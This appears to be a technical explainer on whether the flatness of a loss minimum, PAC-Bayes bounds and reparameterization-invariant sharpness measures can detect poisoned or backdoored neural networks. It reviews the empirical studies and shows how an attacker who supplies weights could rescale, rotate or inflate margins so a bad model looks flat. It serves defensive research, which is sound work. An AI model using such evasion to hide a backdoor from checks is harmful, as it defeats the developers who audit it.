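The theorem can't be applied directly to the clean examples that survive, because they are no longer a random sample if an attacker chose which examples to delete. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) studies an attacker who only deletes examples. The argument above covers deletion because it compares everything with the original sample and counts each missing example as a possible loss of 1.

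### What a bad minimum must look like

The bound limits where a bad minimum can be. Suppose a network with weights w fits its training data but fails on new data. Unless the training sample was unusually unrepresentative, either adding noise of width s to w raises the training loss, or w is far from w₀ compared with s. If w is far enough from w₀, the bound is vacuous and can't rule out a bad minimum there.

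In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the bad network had a test error of 44%, compared with 15.2% for the honest one. The dataset has 50,000 training images. If noise of width s = 0.1 leaves the training fit perfect and does not lower the test error, the kl version of the bound requires a divergence of at least 29,000 for the bad network, which puts it at least 24 units from w₀. For the honest network, the minimum distance is about 13 units. With s = 0.01, these distances fall to 2.4 and 1.3, which an ordinary training run could easily exceed. Because these are only minimum distances, both networks could be equally flat and equally far from w₀ without contradicting the theorem, so measurements are needed to determine whether bad minima really are sharper.

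Sharpness also doesn't prove poisoning. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, and a model's actual loss can be much lower. For example, Keskar and colleagues' large-batch network was sharp but accurate once they had enlarged its training set.

Flatness doesn't certify a point with a high loss either, because the training loss is part of the bound. An untrained network has a divergence of zero, so the theorem guarantees that it performs about as badly on new data as on the training data. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that a bound that relies on flatness alone and covers every training minimum within a permitted trace becomes vacuous once that trace passes a certain level.

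The bound also leaves a gap because it applies to noisy networks drawn from Q, while a developer deploys w, which could have high test error even if nearby networks do not. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) closes the gap by assuming that Gaussian noise does not lower the test error. The paper notes that this should hold in practice for the final weights but need not hold for arbitrary ones. The assumption is less safe here because an attacker may have influenced the final weights. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) instead adds an explicit penalty for moving from the noisy network to its mean. A developer could also deploy one random draw from Q, since Alquier gives a version of the bound that covers a single draw.

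The proof has a more basic limit when it comes to backdoors. L_pop is an average over clean inputs, which rarely or never carry the attacker's trigger, so a network could be wrong on every triggered input without changing L_pop noticeably. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* shows that the risk on attacked inputs can be far higher than the risk on clean ones. In some learning problems, an attacker who first deletes a tiny fraction of the training examples and then alters the test inputs can push the error on the altered inputs to nearly 100%.

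The bound also fails to rule out targeted poisoning, for a similar reason. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) describes an attacker who knows the test example before corrupting the training set. An error bound of 0.22 allows mistakes on up to 22% of clean inputs, and this attacker needs the model to get only that one example wrong.

### A version with gradients in it

In the Gaussian bound, flatness enters through a noisy loss. Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, derived bounds in which it appears as a separate term. For Gaussian noise of width s, one choice of constants in their main theorem gives

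L_pop(Q) ≤ 2 L_S(Q) + 2C [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/α)]/n + (s²/C) G

G is the squared length of the gradient on a single example, averaged over the clean distribution and over draws from Q. Averaging the loss over Q gives one value per example, and C is a number for which the mean of the squares of these values is at most C times their mean. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, C = 1 always works, even if an attacker chose Q.

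G can be large at a stationary point. If the gradients on two examples are +5 and −5, their average is zero but their average square is 25. The clean gradient in robust training is a plain average, so opposing examples can cancel. G averages squares, which can't cancel, so a small G is a stricter test. G is also averaged over new data, so it can be large even when a network fits every training example. Such a network may have tiny gradients on all of those examples and large ones on the new inputs it gets wrong.

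Haddouche and colleagues therefore also give a bound that uses the gradients on the training examples, but it requires further assumptions about how smoothly those gradients vary. Poisoning weakens this bound more, because a replaced example can hide a loss of at most 1, while squared gradients have no such limit. If squared gradients could reach 10,000, replacing 1% of the examples might make their average look as much as 100 too low.

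In the worked example with s = 0.1, the divergence term is 0.20 for C = 1 and 0.10 for C = 0.5. The kl version of the older bound gives 0.095 when the noisy networks fit the sample perfectly, so the new theorem is no tighter here, but its advantage is that it shows what flatness contributes.

Haddouche and colleagues checked the assumption about C by training small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). On both datasets, C fell from about 0.55 to about 0.45 during training. This supports the assumption for networks trained without poisoning. The experiment doesn't show that the bound is useful at the noise width they used, 0.0001, where a squared distance of 100 would give a divergence of 5 billion.

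One of their results does control the divergence through gradients alone, with no separate term for distance. It applies when Q is a Gibbs distribution, which weights each setting of w by its prior probability times exp(−γ · training loss), for some constant γ. An attacker who steers a run into a chosen basin produces some other distribution, so this result does not protect against steering.

### Bounds computed for real networks

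For years, the bounds researchers computed for deep networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative ones for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained each network with SGD on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centered the prior on the network's random initialization, then used gradient descent to adjust the mean and noise width of every weight to minimize the bound. In effect, they searched for the largest region of good weights around the trained network.

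| | One layer of 600 units, true labels | Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Training error of noisy network | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error of noisy network | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound on test error | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

The random-label network is the closest here to a poisoned one, although every label was random and no attacker chose them. Its divergence was 39 times that of the same architecture trained on true labels. The theorem explains part of the difference, because the random-label network's training error of 11.2% and test error of 50.3% required a divergence of at least about 19,000. On true labels, the bounds were informative but loose, at five to seven times the measured error, while held-out images gave an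 upper limit on the error of about 3%.

More recent bounds reach much larger models by compressing them. Q becomes a single network with rounded weights, and P assigns a probability of about 2^(−b) to a network with a b-bit description, so the divergence is roughly b · ln 2. This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea of counting bits. Flatness still helps because rounding perturbs the weights, and even coarse rounding raises the loss only a little where the loss is flat.

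Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this to models of up to 8 billion parameters that judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They froze each model and trained only an adapter, a small set of adjustments to its weights. The smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model took 80 bits to store. With about 300,000 examples, the guaranteed upper limits on error for their most compressed adapters ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. Standard adapters took 0.8 to 28 million bits, and their bounds were all vacuous. Compression raised the measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues computed guarantees for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, programming and other tasks that were within 6 to 11 percentage points of its measured accuracy.

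Both sets of guarantees assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. If somebody had replaced 1% of Lamb and colleagues' examples, a guarantee of 16.9% would become 17.9%. If the frozen model contained a backdoor, the guarantee would still be valid but wouldn't reveal it, because the prior treats the frozen model as given.

Such tight results depend on training very few parameters. For practical networks trained without this restriction, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, judge that existing bounds are often vacuous or too loose to track performance. The evidence for using sharpness as a test on these networks is therefore mainly experimental.

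## Can rescaling the weights change the verdict?

Rescaling the weights can change the verdict if sharpness is measured in the usual ways. In many networks, anyone with the weights can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing any output, but the largest curvature may become many times higher. Researchers have responded with measures that are unaffected by some of these changes, but not all. A comparison of clean and poisoned models therefore needs the same correction for both, and the models need to have similar clean loss.

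### Moving scale between layers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the standard objection to flatness. It relies on a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common neural network function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any α > 0, relu(αz) = α · relu(z). So in a network with hidden-layer weights θ₁ and output-layer weights θ₂, multiplying θ₁ by α and dividing θ₂ by α leaves every output the same. Both versions have the same test error and the same backdoor, if there is one.

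The smallest example has two weights and one training example:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁x), with x = 1, target 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 and both weights positive is a minimum with zero loss. The Hessian there has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The largest curvature is therefore 2 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and 100.01 at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, although the function is the same at both points.

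The same thing happens in larger networks. The loss is equal at (θ₁, θ₂) and (αθ₁, θ₂/α). Differentiating this equality twice shows that the rescaling divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second by α², and leaves the cross terms unchanged. If the Hessian at a minimum is nonzero, the right choice of α can make its largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. A good minimum of this kind can therefore be rescaled to be sharper than any given bad one.

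Ignoring a few extreme curvatures does not solve the problem. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen level. For example, if r = 10,000 and m = 500, rescaling can push at least 9,500 eigenvalues above that level.

The box that Keskar and colleagues used for their batch-size experiments has a related weakness because it lets each weight move by at least ε, however small the weight is. If the first layer shrinks far enough, the box includes the point where all of that layer's weights are zero, and there the network gives the same output for every input. In the two-weight network with ε = 0.001, their sharpness score is 0.0008 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (0.001, 1000).

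Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, the size of the region with low loss, also fails because this volume can be infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks it is infinite for every minimum where no layer is entirely zero, so it can't distinguish between those minima. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has an area of 0.46. The part between 10 and 100 adds another 0.46, as does each further tenfold increase in w₁, so the total area is infinite. Volume can distinguish minima only if something limits the region, such as a penalty on large weights.

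Rescaling also changes the gradient. A point where the gradient is exactly zero stays stationary, but a small gradient can grow. If the clean gradient is 0.01 for each of two weights, its length is 0.014. With α = 10, the two entries become 0.001 and 0.1, and the length becomes 0.1. So whether a point passes a threshold for "approximately stationary" also depends on the scale of the weights.

### When rescaling can make a minimum look flatter

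In the two-weight network, rescaling can raise the curvature without limit but cannot lower it below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂. Rescaling can therefore make a good model look very sharp, but no choice of α makes this network look flatter than it does at (1, 1).

The total curvature of any pair of ReLU layers has a similar floor. If t₁ and t₂ are the sums of the curvatures for the weights in each layer, rescaling changes the total to t₁/α² + α²t₂, which is never below 2√(t₁t₂). At (10, 0.1), t₁ is 0.01 and t₂ is 100, so the floor is again 2. Developers can estimate both sums with Hutchinson's method and compare the floors of two models instead of the curvatures at their stored weights.

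The objection shows that misleading minima exist, but not how often training reaches them. Many training runs include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In this example that sum, w₁² + w₂², equals the curvature, so the penalty pulls the weights toward the balanced point (1, 1).

The floor disappears under other changes of coordinates. Suppose w = g(η), where η is a new variable that describes the same model. At a stationary point, the curvature in η is the curvature in w times the square of g's slope. The one-weight function (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has a curvature of 8.9 at its better minimum and 7.1 at its worse one. If η stretches the axis twofold around the better minimum and leaves it unchanged around the worse one, the 8.9 falls to 2.2 and the better minimum becomes the flatter of the two.

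Some networks use such coordinates in practice. Weight normalization writes a weight vector as s · v/‖v‖ and trains the number s and the vector v separately. The length of v doesn't affect the output, so multiplying v by 10 divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Making v longer can therefore make a bad model look as flat as one likes. Dinh and colleagues expect something similar for batch normalization, a common kind of layer that standardizes the values passing through it.

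Rescaling does not refute the PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for every rescaled version of the network, although it may be informative for one and vacuous for another. Dinh and colleagues trace the apparent conflict to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which stays the same when the prior and posterior are both expressed in new coordinates, whereas flatness can change.

### Confident models look flatter

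Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a model can reduce its measured curvature just by becoming more confident. With two classes, let the margin m be the logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) in favor of the correct class. The probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is −ln p. The second derivative of the loss with respect to m is p(1 − p).

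The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is about 0.105 at a margin of 2 and about 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Multiplying every logit by 5 raises an example's margin from 2 to 10 without changing any predicted class. Unlike scaling one ReLU layer up and the next down by the same factor, this changes the probabilities, and the loss on the example falls from 0.127 to 0.000045.

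The curvature with respect to the weights also falls. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) gives the last layer's Hessian for a single example as the product of a matrix of second derivatives in the logits and hhᵀ, where h is the feature vector entering the last layer. If the last layer's weights grow fivefold, h stays the same and the curvature falls by a factor of about 2,300. If the features grow fivefold instead, the curvature still falls by a factor of about 90, even though hhᵀ grows 25-fold.

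Rescaling matters for models that fit their clean training data perfectly, such as those Liu and colleagues produced. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, increasing the margins still lowers the loss, so the measured curvature depends partly on how long training continued. A bad model could look flatter than a good one only because it trained longer.

Matching the average loss helps but isn't always enough. A model with a margin of 2 on every example has an average loss of 0.127. Another with a margin of 10 on 98.7% of examples and −10 on the rest has nearly the same loss, but its curvature in the logit is about 2,300 times lower. This curvature is tiny for both confident mistakes and confident correct answers, so a comparison should match accuracy as well as loss.

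### Perturbing each weight in proportion to its size

One remedy is to make perturbations larger where the weights are larger. Filter normalization, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for drawing loss landscapes, does this for a whole filter at a time. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel in a convolutional layer. The method draws a random direction d and rescales the part dᵢ that belongs to filter fᵢ:

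dᵢ → dᵢ · ‖fᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

It then plots the loss at w + t·d for a range of t. This removes the effect of rescaling entire filters, so networks that differ only in that way have comparable plots. But a plot still shows only one or two random directions, and can easily miss a few sharp directions among millions.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned the idea into a measure, adaptive sharpness, and proved that it is invariant to rescaling:

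max of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ r

In the version for individual weights, T is a diagonal matrix with entries |w₁|, …, |wₙ|, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Multiplying a weight by α also multiplies its permitted movement by α, so the region of allowed perturbations rescales with the network. At a minimum and for small r, the sharpness is about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue of THT. That eigenvalue is 2 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

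The correction works for positive rescaling, but other changes can still alter the result. It also makes the measure sensitive to some changes that don't affect plain curvature. The values below come from small worked examples.

| Change to the model | Largest eigenvalue of H | Largest eigenvalue of THT |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 1) become (10, 0.1) in a ReLU network | 2 → 100.01 | 2 → 2 |
| Weights (−1, 1) become (100, 102) before a softmax | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 2,142 |
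| Rotation of query and key weights over 64 coordinates | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0.03 |
| Margin rises from 2 to 10 | 0.105 → 0.000045 | 0.42 → 0.0045 |

The second row concerns softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 101 to both weights leaves the predictions unchanged. But it makes both weights large, so adaptive sharpness allows them large perturbations. Kwon and colleagues discuss a similar problem with biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums, and conclude that perturbations to biases should not scale with the size of the biases.

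The third row concerns attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each piece of the input influences the others. One row of query weights q and one row of key weights k affect the output only through their dot product, and the loss in this example is ½(q·k − 1)². If q = k = (1, 0, …, 0), the dot product is 1. Rotating both vectors until all 64 entries of each equal 1/8 keeps the dot product at 1 but lowers the adaptive measure from 2 to 0.03. The rotation makes the model look flatter, as someone hiding a bad model would want.

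### Relative flatness and its assumptions

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, correct the curvature itself instead of the perturbation. For each layer l they compute

‖w_l‖² · h_max(l)

where w_l contains the layer's weights and h_max(l) is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for that layer alone. Multiplying the layer by α raises the first factor by α² and lowers the second by α². For both versions of the two-weight network, each layer scores 1. Another version uses the trace in place of the largest eigenvalue.

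To test the correction, Petzka and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with four ways of setting the initial weights and four batch sizes. They then rescaled the layers of each network by random factors between 5 and 25, which changed the weights but not the function the network computed. The corrected measures kept the same values, and so the same correlation with the generalization gap, while the correlation for the uncorrected measures became very weak. None of these networks had been poisoned.

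The layer measure is invariant only to rescaling a whole layer by one factor, so it can still change if someone multiplies all the weights entering one neuron by α and divides all those leaving it by α. For a neuron with incoming weights w_j and Hessian H_j, Petzka and colleagues give the alternative measure w_jᵀH_jw_j, which is invariant to both kinds of rescaling.

A later paper from the same group, *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), gives a theory that connects the measure to performance on new data. According to the summary in *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), the theory splits the generalization gap into two terms. One reflects how well the training sample represents the distribution, and the other how well the model tolerates changes in its features. Relative flatness addresses only the second. The link to generalization also requires that labels stay the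 same when features change slightly.

Poisoning can violate both conditions. A mislabeled image may have nearly the same features as correctly labeled ones, so the label changes within a small neighborhood. A clean sample does not represent inputs with a trigger, so a low value measured on clean data does not rule out a backdoor.

Researchers often replace relative flatness with an upper bound that is cheaper to compute, and this can bring back the dependence on how the weights are stored. For the last layer, with weights W and probabilities p, Opazo examines the proxy

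‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

The softmax shift in the table leaves the exact measure unchanged but makes this proxy about 10,000 times as large. Subtracting the average row of W from every row fixes this. Even then, the proxy is a loose bound. In networks trained on modular addition, it was 103 to 108 times the exact measure.

Opazo also trained five pairs of networks in which shifts alone kept the proxy about 100 times as high for one network as for its twin. In every pair, both networks began to generalize at the same step. In separate tests, training with the proxy as a penalty made equivalent networks behave differently after a single update. A correction that works for measurement is therefore worth checking again before it is added to the training objective.

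### Measuring functions instead of weights

More recent methods treat all equivalent settings of the weights as one point and measure curvature in the resulting space, called a quotient space. This suits transformers because the equivalent settings of the query and key matrices differ by more than rotations. One can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key matrix. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that such freedom makes half the weights redundant in a standard attention layer with equal dimensions.

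Their measure, geodesic sharpness, is

max of L(γ(1)) − L(γ(0)) over starting velocities ξ with ‖ξ‖_w ≤ r

Here γ is a path that starts at the model's weights with velocity ξ and is as straight as possible in the quotient. The length ‖ξ‖_w depends on the weights in a way that gives equivalent models equal lengths. In the two-weight network, these paths change both weights by the same percentage, and the curvature along them is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

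For attention layers, da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the paths, so they use a second-order approximation. More than one definition of length respects the symmetries, and removing some other symmetries may take too much computation. The measure's correlation with the generalization gap also differed in sign between their image and text models, so its value alone does not indicate which model is better.

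*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compares the curvature of the loss with the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. It proves that this comparison gives the same result after any smooth change of weights that preserves the function. The proof applies at stationary points, where a term proportional to the gradient vanishes. At a poisoned point with a small but nonzero clean gradient, that term can remain unless the change is linear, as ReLU rescaling is.

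*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures distance by how much the outputs on the training examples change. It requires every weight change outside the symmetries to alter at least one of these outputs. With one output per example, this needs at least as many training examples as nonredundant weights. Large networks are often trained on fewer examples than that, so some weight changes may affect only other inputs, including triggered ones.

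Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the symmetry quotient and derives an upper limit on it. If a network trained with squared loss fits its data perfectly, the trace is at most 2B/η wherever small deviations do not grow on average under SGD, where B is the batch size and η is the step size. In a small ReLU network, all 11 stable combinations of B and η satisfied this limit. With B = 5 and η = 0.1, the limit is 100 whether the training data are clean or poisoned. Miyagawa links low curvature to good performance on new data only under further assumptions, including that the training examples cover the distribution well.

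### Who controls the weights?

If an attacker can only add examples to the training set, the developer still chooses the architecture, initial weights, step size and weight decay. The attacker cannot directly multiply one layer's weights by ten. But poisoning could change the scale of the weights or the size of the margins, and a difference in raw curvature may reflect either change. Both models should therefore be trained with the same weight decay, step size and batch size.

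An attacker who supplies finished weights can choose whichever version of the same function looks least suspicious, or increase the model's confidence without changing any predicted class. A developer can normalize the weights for known symmetries before measuring sharpness, for example by balancing ReLU layers and centering the last layer's rows, because neither step changes the model's output probabilities. Dividing the logits by a positive constant can bring two models to a similar loss, but it does change their probabilities. None of these steps removes a backdoor, because they all leave the predicted classes unchanged.

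## Does sharpness predict test error among honestly trained models?

Sharpness predicts test error only in some settings. In a study of about 2,000 small image classifiers, the best sharpness measure ranked roughly three quarters of model pairs correctly by test error. Later studies found that each measure misranks models under some training changes, and that in some groups the sharper models perform better. Sharpness also depends heavily on training settings, especially the learning rate. A test for poisoning therefore needs to compare a suspect model with clean models trained with the same settings.

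### Scoring a measure

To score a measure, researchers train many models with different settings and rank them twice, once by the measure and once by the generalization gap. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares the two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly.

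A positive τ can come from a single setting, as in this invented example:

| Depth | Learning rate | Sharpness | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Low | 4 | 22 points |
| Shallow | High | 5 | 20 points |
| Deep | Low | 1 | 12 points |
| Deep | High | 2 | 10 points |

The shallow models are sharper and have larger gaps, so the rankings by sharpness and by gap agree on all four pairs that mix depths. They disagree on both pairs with equal depth, where only the learning rate changes. τ is still positive, at (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

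Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues proposed a stricter score, Ψ, to expose such cases in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). To calculate Ψ, they compute τ within groups of models that differ in only one setting, average the results for each setting, and then average across settings. In the example, τ is 1 for depth and −1 for the learning rate, so Ψ is 0. Among their models, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

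### Thousands of image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They used three values for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 3⁷ = 2,187 in all. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss alone could have predicted which networks would generalize better. Repeat runs and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

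The most successful of more than 40 measures was a form of sharpness close to the one Keskar and colleagues had used. For each network, the researchers found how far the weights could move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeded 10%. Networks that tolerated less movement counted as sharper. This measure had a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516. A version with random perturbations scored 0.365 and 0.315. As a benchmark, the researchers ranked the networks by their true generalization gap plus random errors of about two percentage points. This ranking scored 0.714 and 0.487.

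They also ranked the networks by common rules of thumb, such as "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap". The table shows τ when only one setting changes.

| Setting that changes | Worst-case sharpness | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
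| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |

For the learning rate and weight decay, sharpness is hardly better than the rule of thumb, so someone who knows those settings gains little by measuring it. Still, even for someone who knows any two of the settings, learning which of two networks is sharper removes at least 5% of the uncertainty about which has the larger gap. No other measure in the study did better on this test, but a 5% reduction is weak evidence for judging a single model.

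Jiang and colleagues avoided varying the share of random labels because they considered doing so an artificial way to produce differences in generalization. Their study therefore doesn't show how sharpness responds to corrupted data.

### Good on average, wrong in particular cases

A measure that is always right for nine changes to training and always wrong for a tenth has an average error of only 10%, which hides the complete failure. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore scored each measure by its worst case. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, depths, widths and training set sizes. Each comparison, which they called an environment, changed one setting and used ten random seeds on each side, giving 100 pairs of networks. A measure's error in each environment was the share of pairs for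 which it predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap.

They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time. Most measures predicted the effect of training set size well, but the effect of depth was harder to predict. One flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes theory worked well for the change from three to four layers and failed for the change from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where no measure did much better than chance on average. Jiang and colleagues had found measures that predicted the effect of depth well on the same dataset, but with a different range of networks.

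Some apparent failures come from noise. Dziugaite and colleagues kept only 328 of the 4,000 environments that changed just the width, because in the rest the gap changed too little to distinguish from random variation between runs. It is also harsh to reject a measure for one complete failure among thousands of environments. The worst case still matters for detecting poison, because a developer usually uses one training setup and may not know whether the measure fails there.

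### Modern architectures

Both studies used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger models and used adaptive sharpness, which does not change when ReLU layers are rescaled. They tested a strong claim, that sharpness and test error rise together, and a weaker one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. The weaker claim would be enough for a test used only to clear flat models of suspicion.

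Neither claim held for 56 vision transformers (image classifiers built from attention layers) trained on the large ImageNet dataset. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Adaptive sharpness had almost no correlation with test error when the researchers rescaled every model's logits to a standard scale. Without that step the correlation was negative, so flatter models tended to have higher error.

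The team also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. Nearly all had been further trained on ImageNet with varied settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions were most accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the sharper versions consistently made fewer errors on sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs. The learning rate may explain this. Low rates change the pretrained features less, and those features work better on unfamiliar images. Low rates also leave the model in a sharper minimum, so sharpness and accuracy on such images rise together without one causing the other.

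To check whether model type or dataset size was responsible, the researchers trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation fell to 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. For the transformers, the correlation was as low as −0.68, and many models with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

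A simple linear model shows why one measure may not suit every task. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two trainable weights. At a minimum, and with suitably scaled perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 for both measures, whereas (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give an average-case sharpness of 2 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The first is the better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second if many do, but a developer cannot tell from sharpness which kind of task they have.

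Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models trained on the same examples, and they excluded differences in label noise because these change the loss surface. Their results therefore don't show whether corrupted data raises sharpness when the training settings stay the same.

### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Sharpness is linked to the learning rate η partly because gradient descent overshoots by more and more in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, this threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step lands on the other side of the minimum but half as far away. At 250, it lands 1.5 times as far away.

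In the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², gradient descent with step size η can move to a flatter minimum when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where e = w₁w₂ − 1 is the network's error. While the error is large, the two weights therefore move closer together in size, which lowers the curvature of the nearby minima. If a run starts at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.11 with η = 0.021, the curvature is about 100 and 2/η is about 95. The error grows until the loss reaches about 6, then shrinks, and the run settles at a minimum with a curvature of about 90. The network computes the same function at this minimum as at the sharper one near the start, so the step size alone accounts for the difference in sharpness.

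In deep networks, training also pushes sharpness up toward the boundary. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when every step uses the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays close to it. This regime is known as the edge of stability. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling over longer periods. Lowering the learning rate partway through made the eigenvalue rise again to the new, higher limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behavior and proved why its final sharpness is just below 2/η. If training reaches this regime, the largest eigenvalue ends near 200 for η = 0.01 and near 100 for η = 0.02, whether the dataset is easy or hard.

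With small batches, each step follows the loss on a different sample, so stability depends on the curvatures of the individual batches as well as that of the full loss (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026). Andreyev and Beneventano measure "batch sharpness", roughly the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. They prove that training can become unstable when batch sharpness exceeds about 2/η, even if the largest eigenvalue of the full loss is lower.

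### Changing the eigenvalue without changing the accuracy

If a small maximum Hessian eigenvalue caused good generalization, reducing it should reliably improve test accuracy. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) tested this by changing one part of training at a time and stopping each run at 99% training accuracy. Most of its experiments used VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

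Higher learning rates lowered the eigenvalue for batches of 100 and of 5,000 images. Test accuracy improved with the small batches but soon stopped improving with the large ones. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar eigenvalues. When the researchers raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion, the eigenvalue fell while accuracy stayed about the same.

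Dropout gave a similar result in a small network trained on pictures of clothing. More dropout generally lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy improved only up to a dropout rate of about 20%. In one setup, a rate of 70% produced a flatter but less accurate network than a rate of 10%. Batch normalization changed accuracy considerably but often left the eigenvalue almost the same.

These results concern a single measure, and Kaur and colleagues note that they may not hold for others, such as the trace. They also depend on architecture, since higher learning rates improved accuracy for large batches too in networks with batch normalization.

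### Better models in sharper minima

Regularization, any technique intended to prevent overfitting, can improve a model while making its minimum sharper. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) gives an early example, in which regularized image classifiers tended to have larger top eigenvalues and generalize better.

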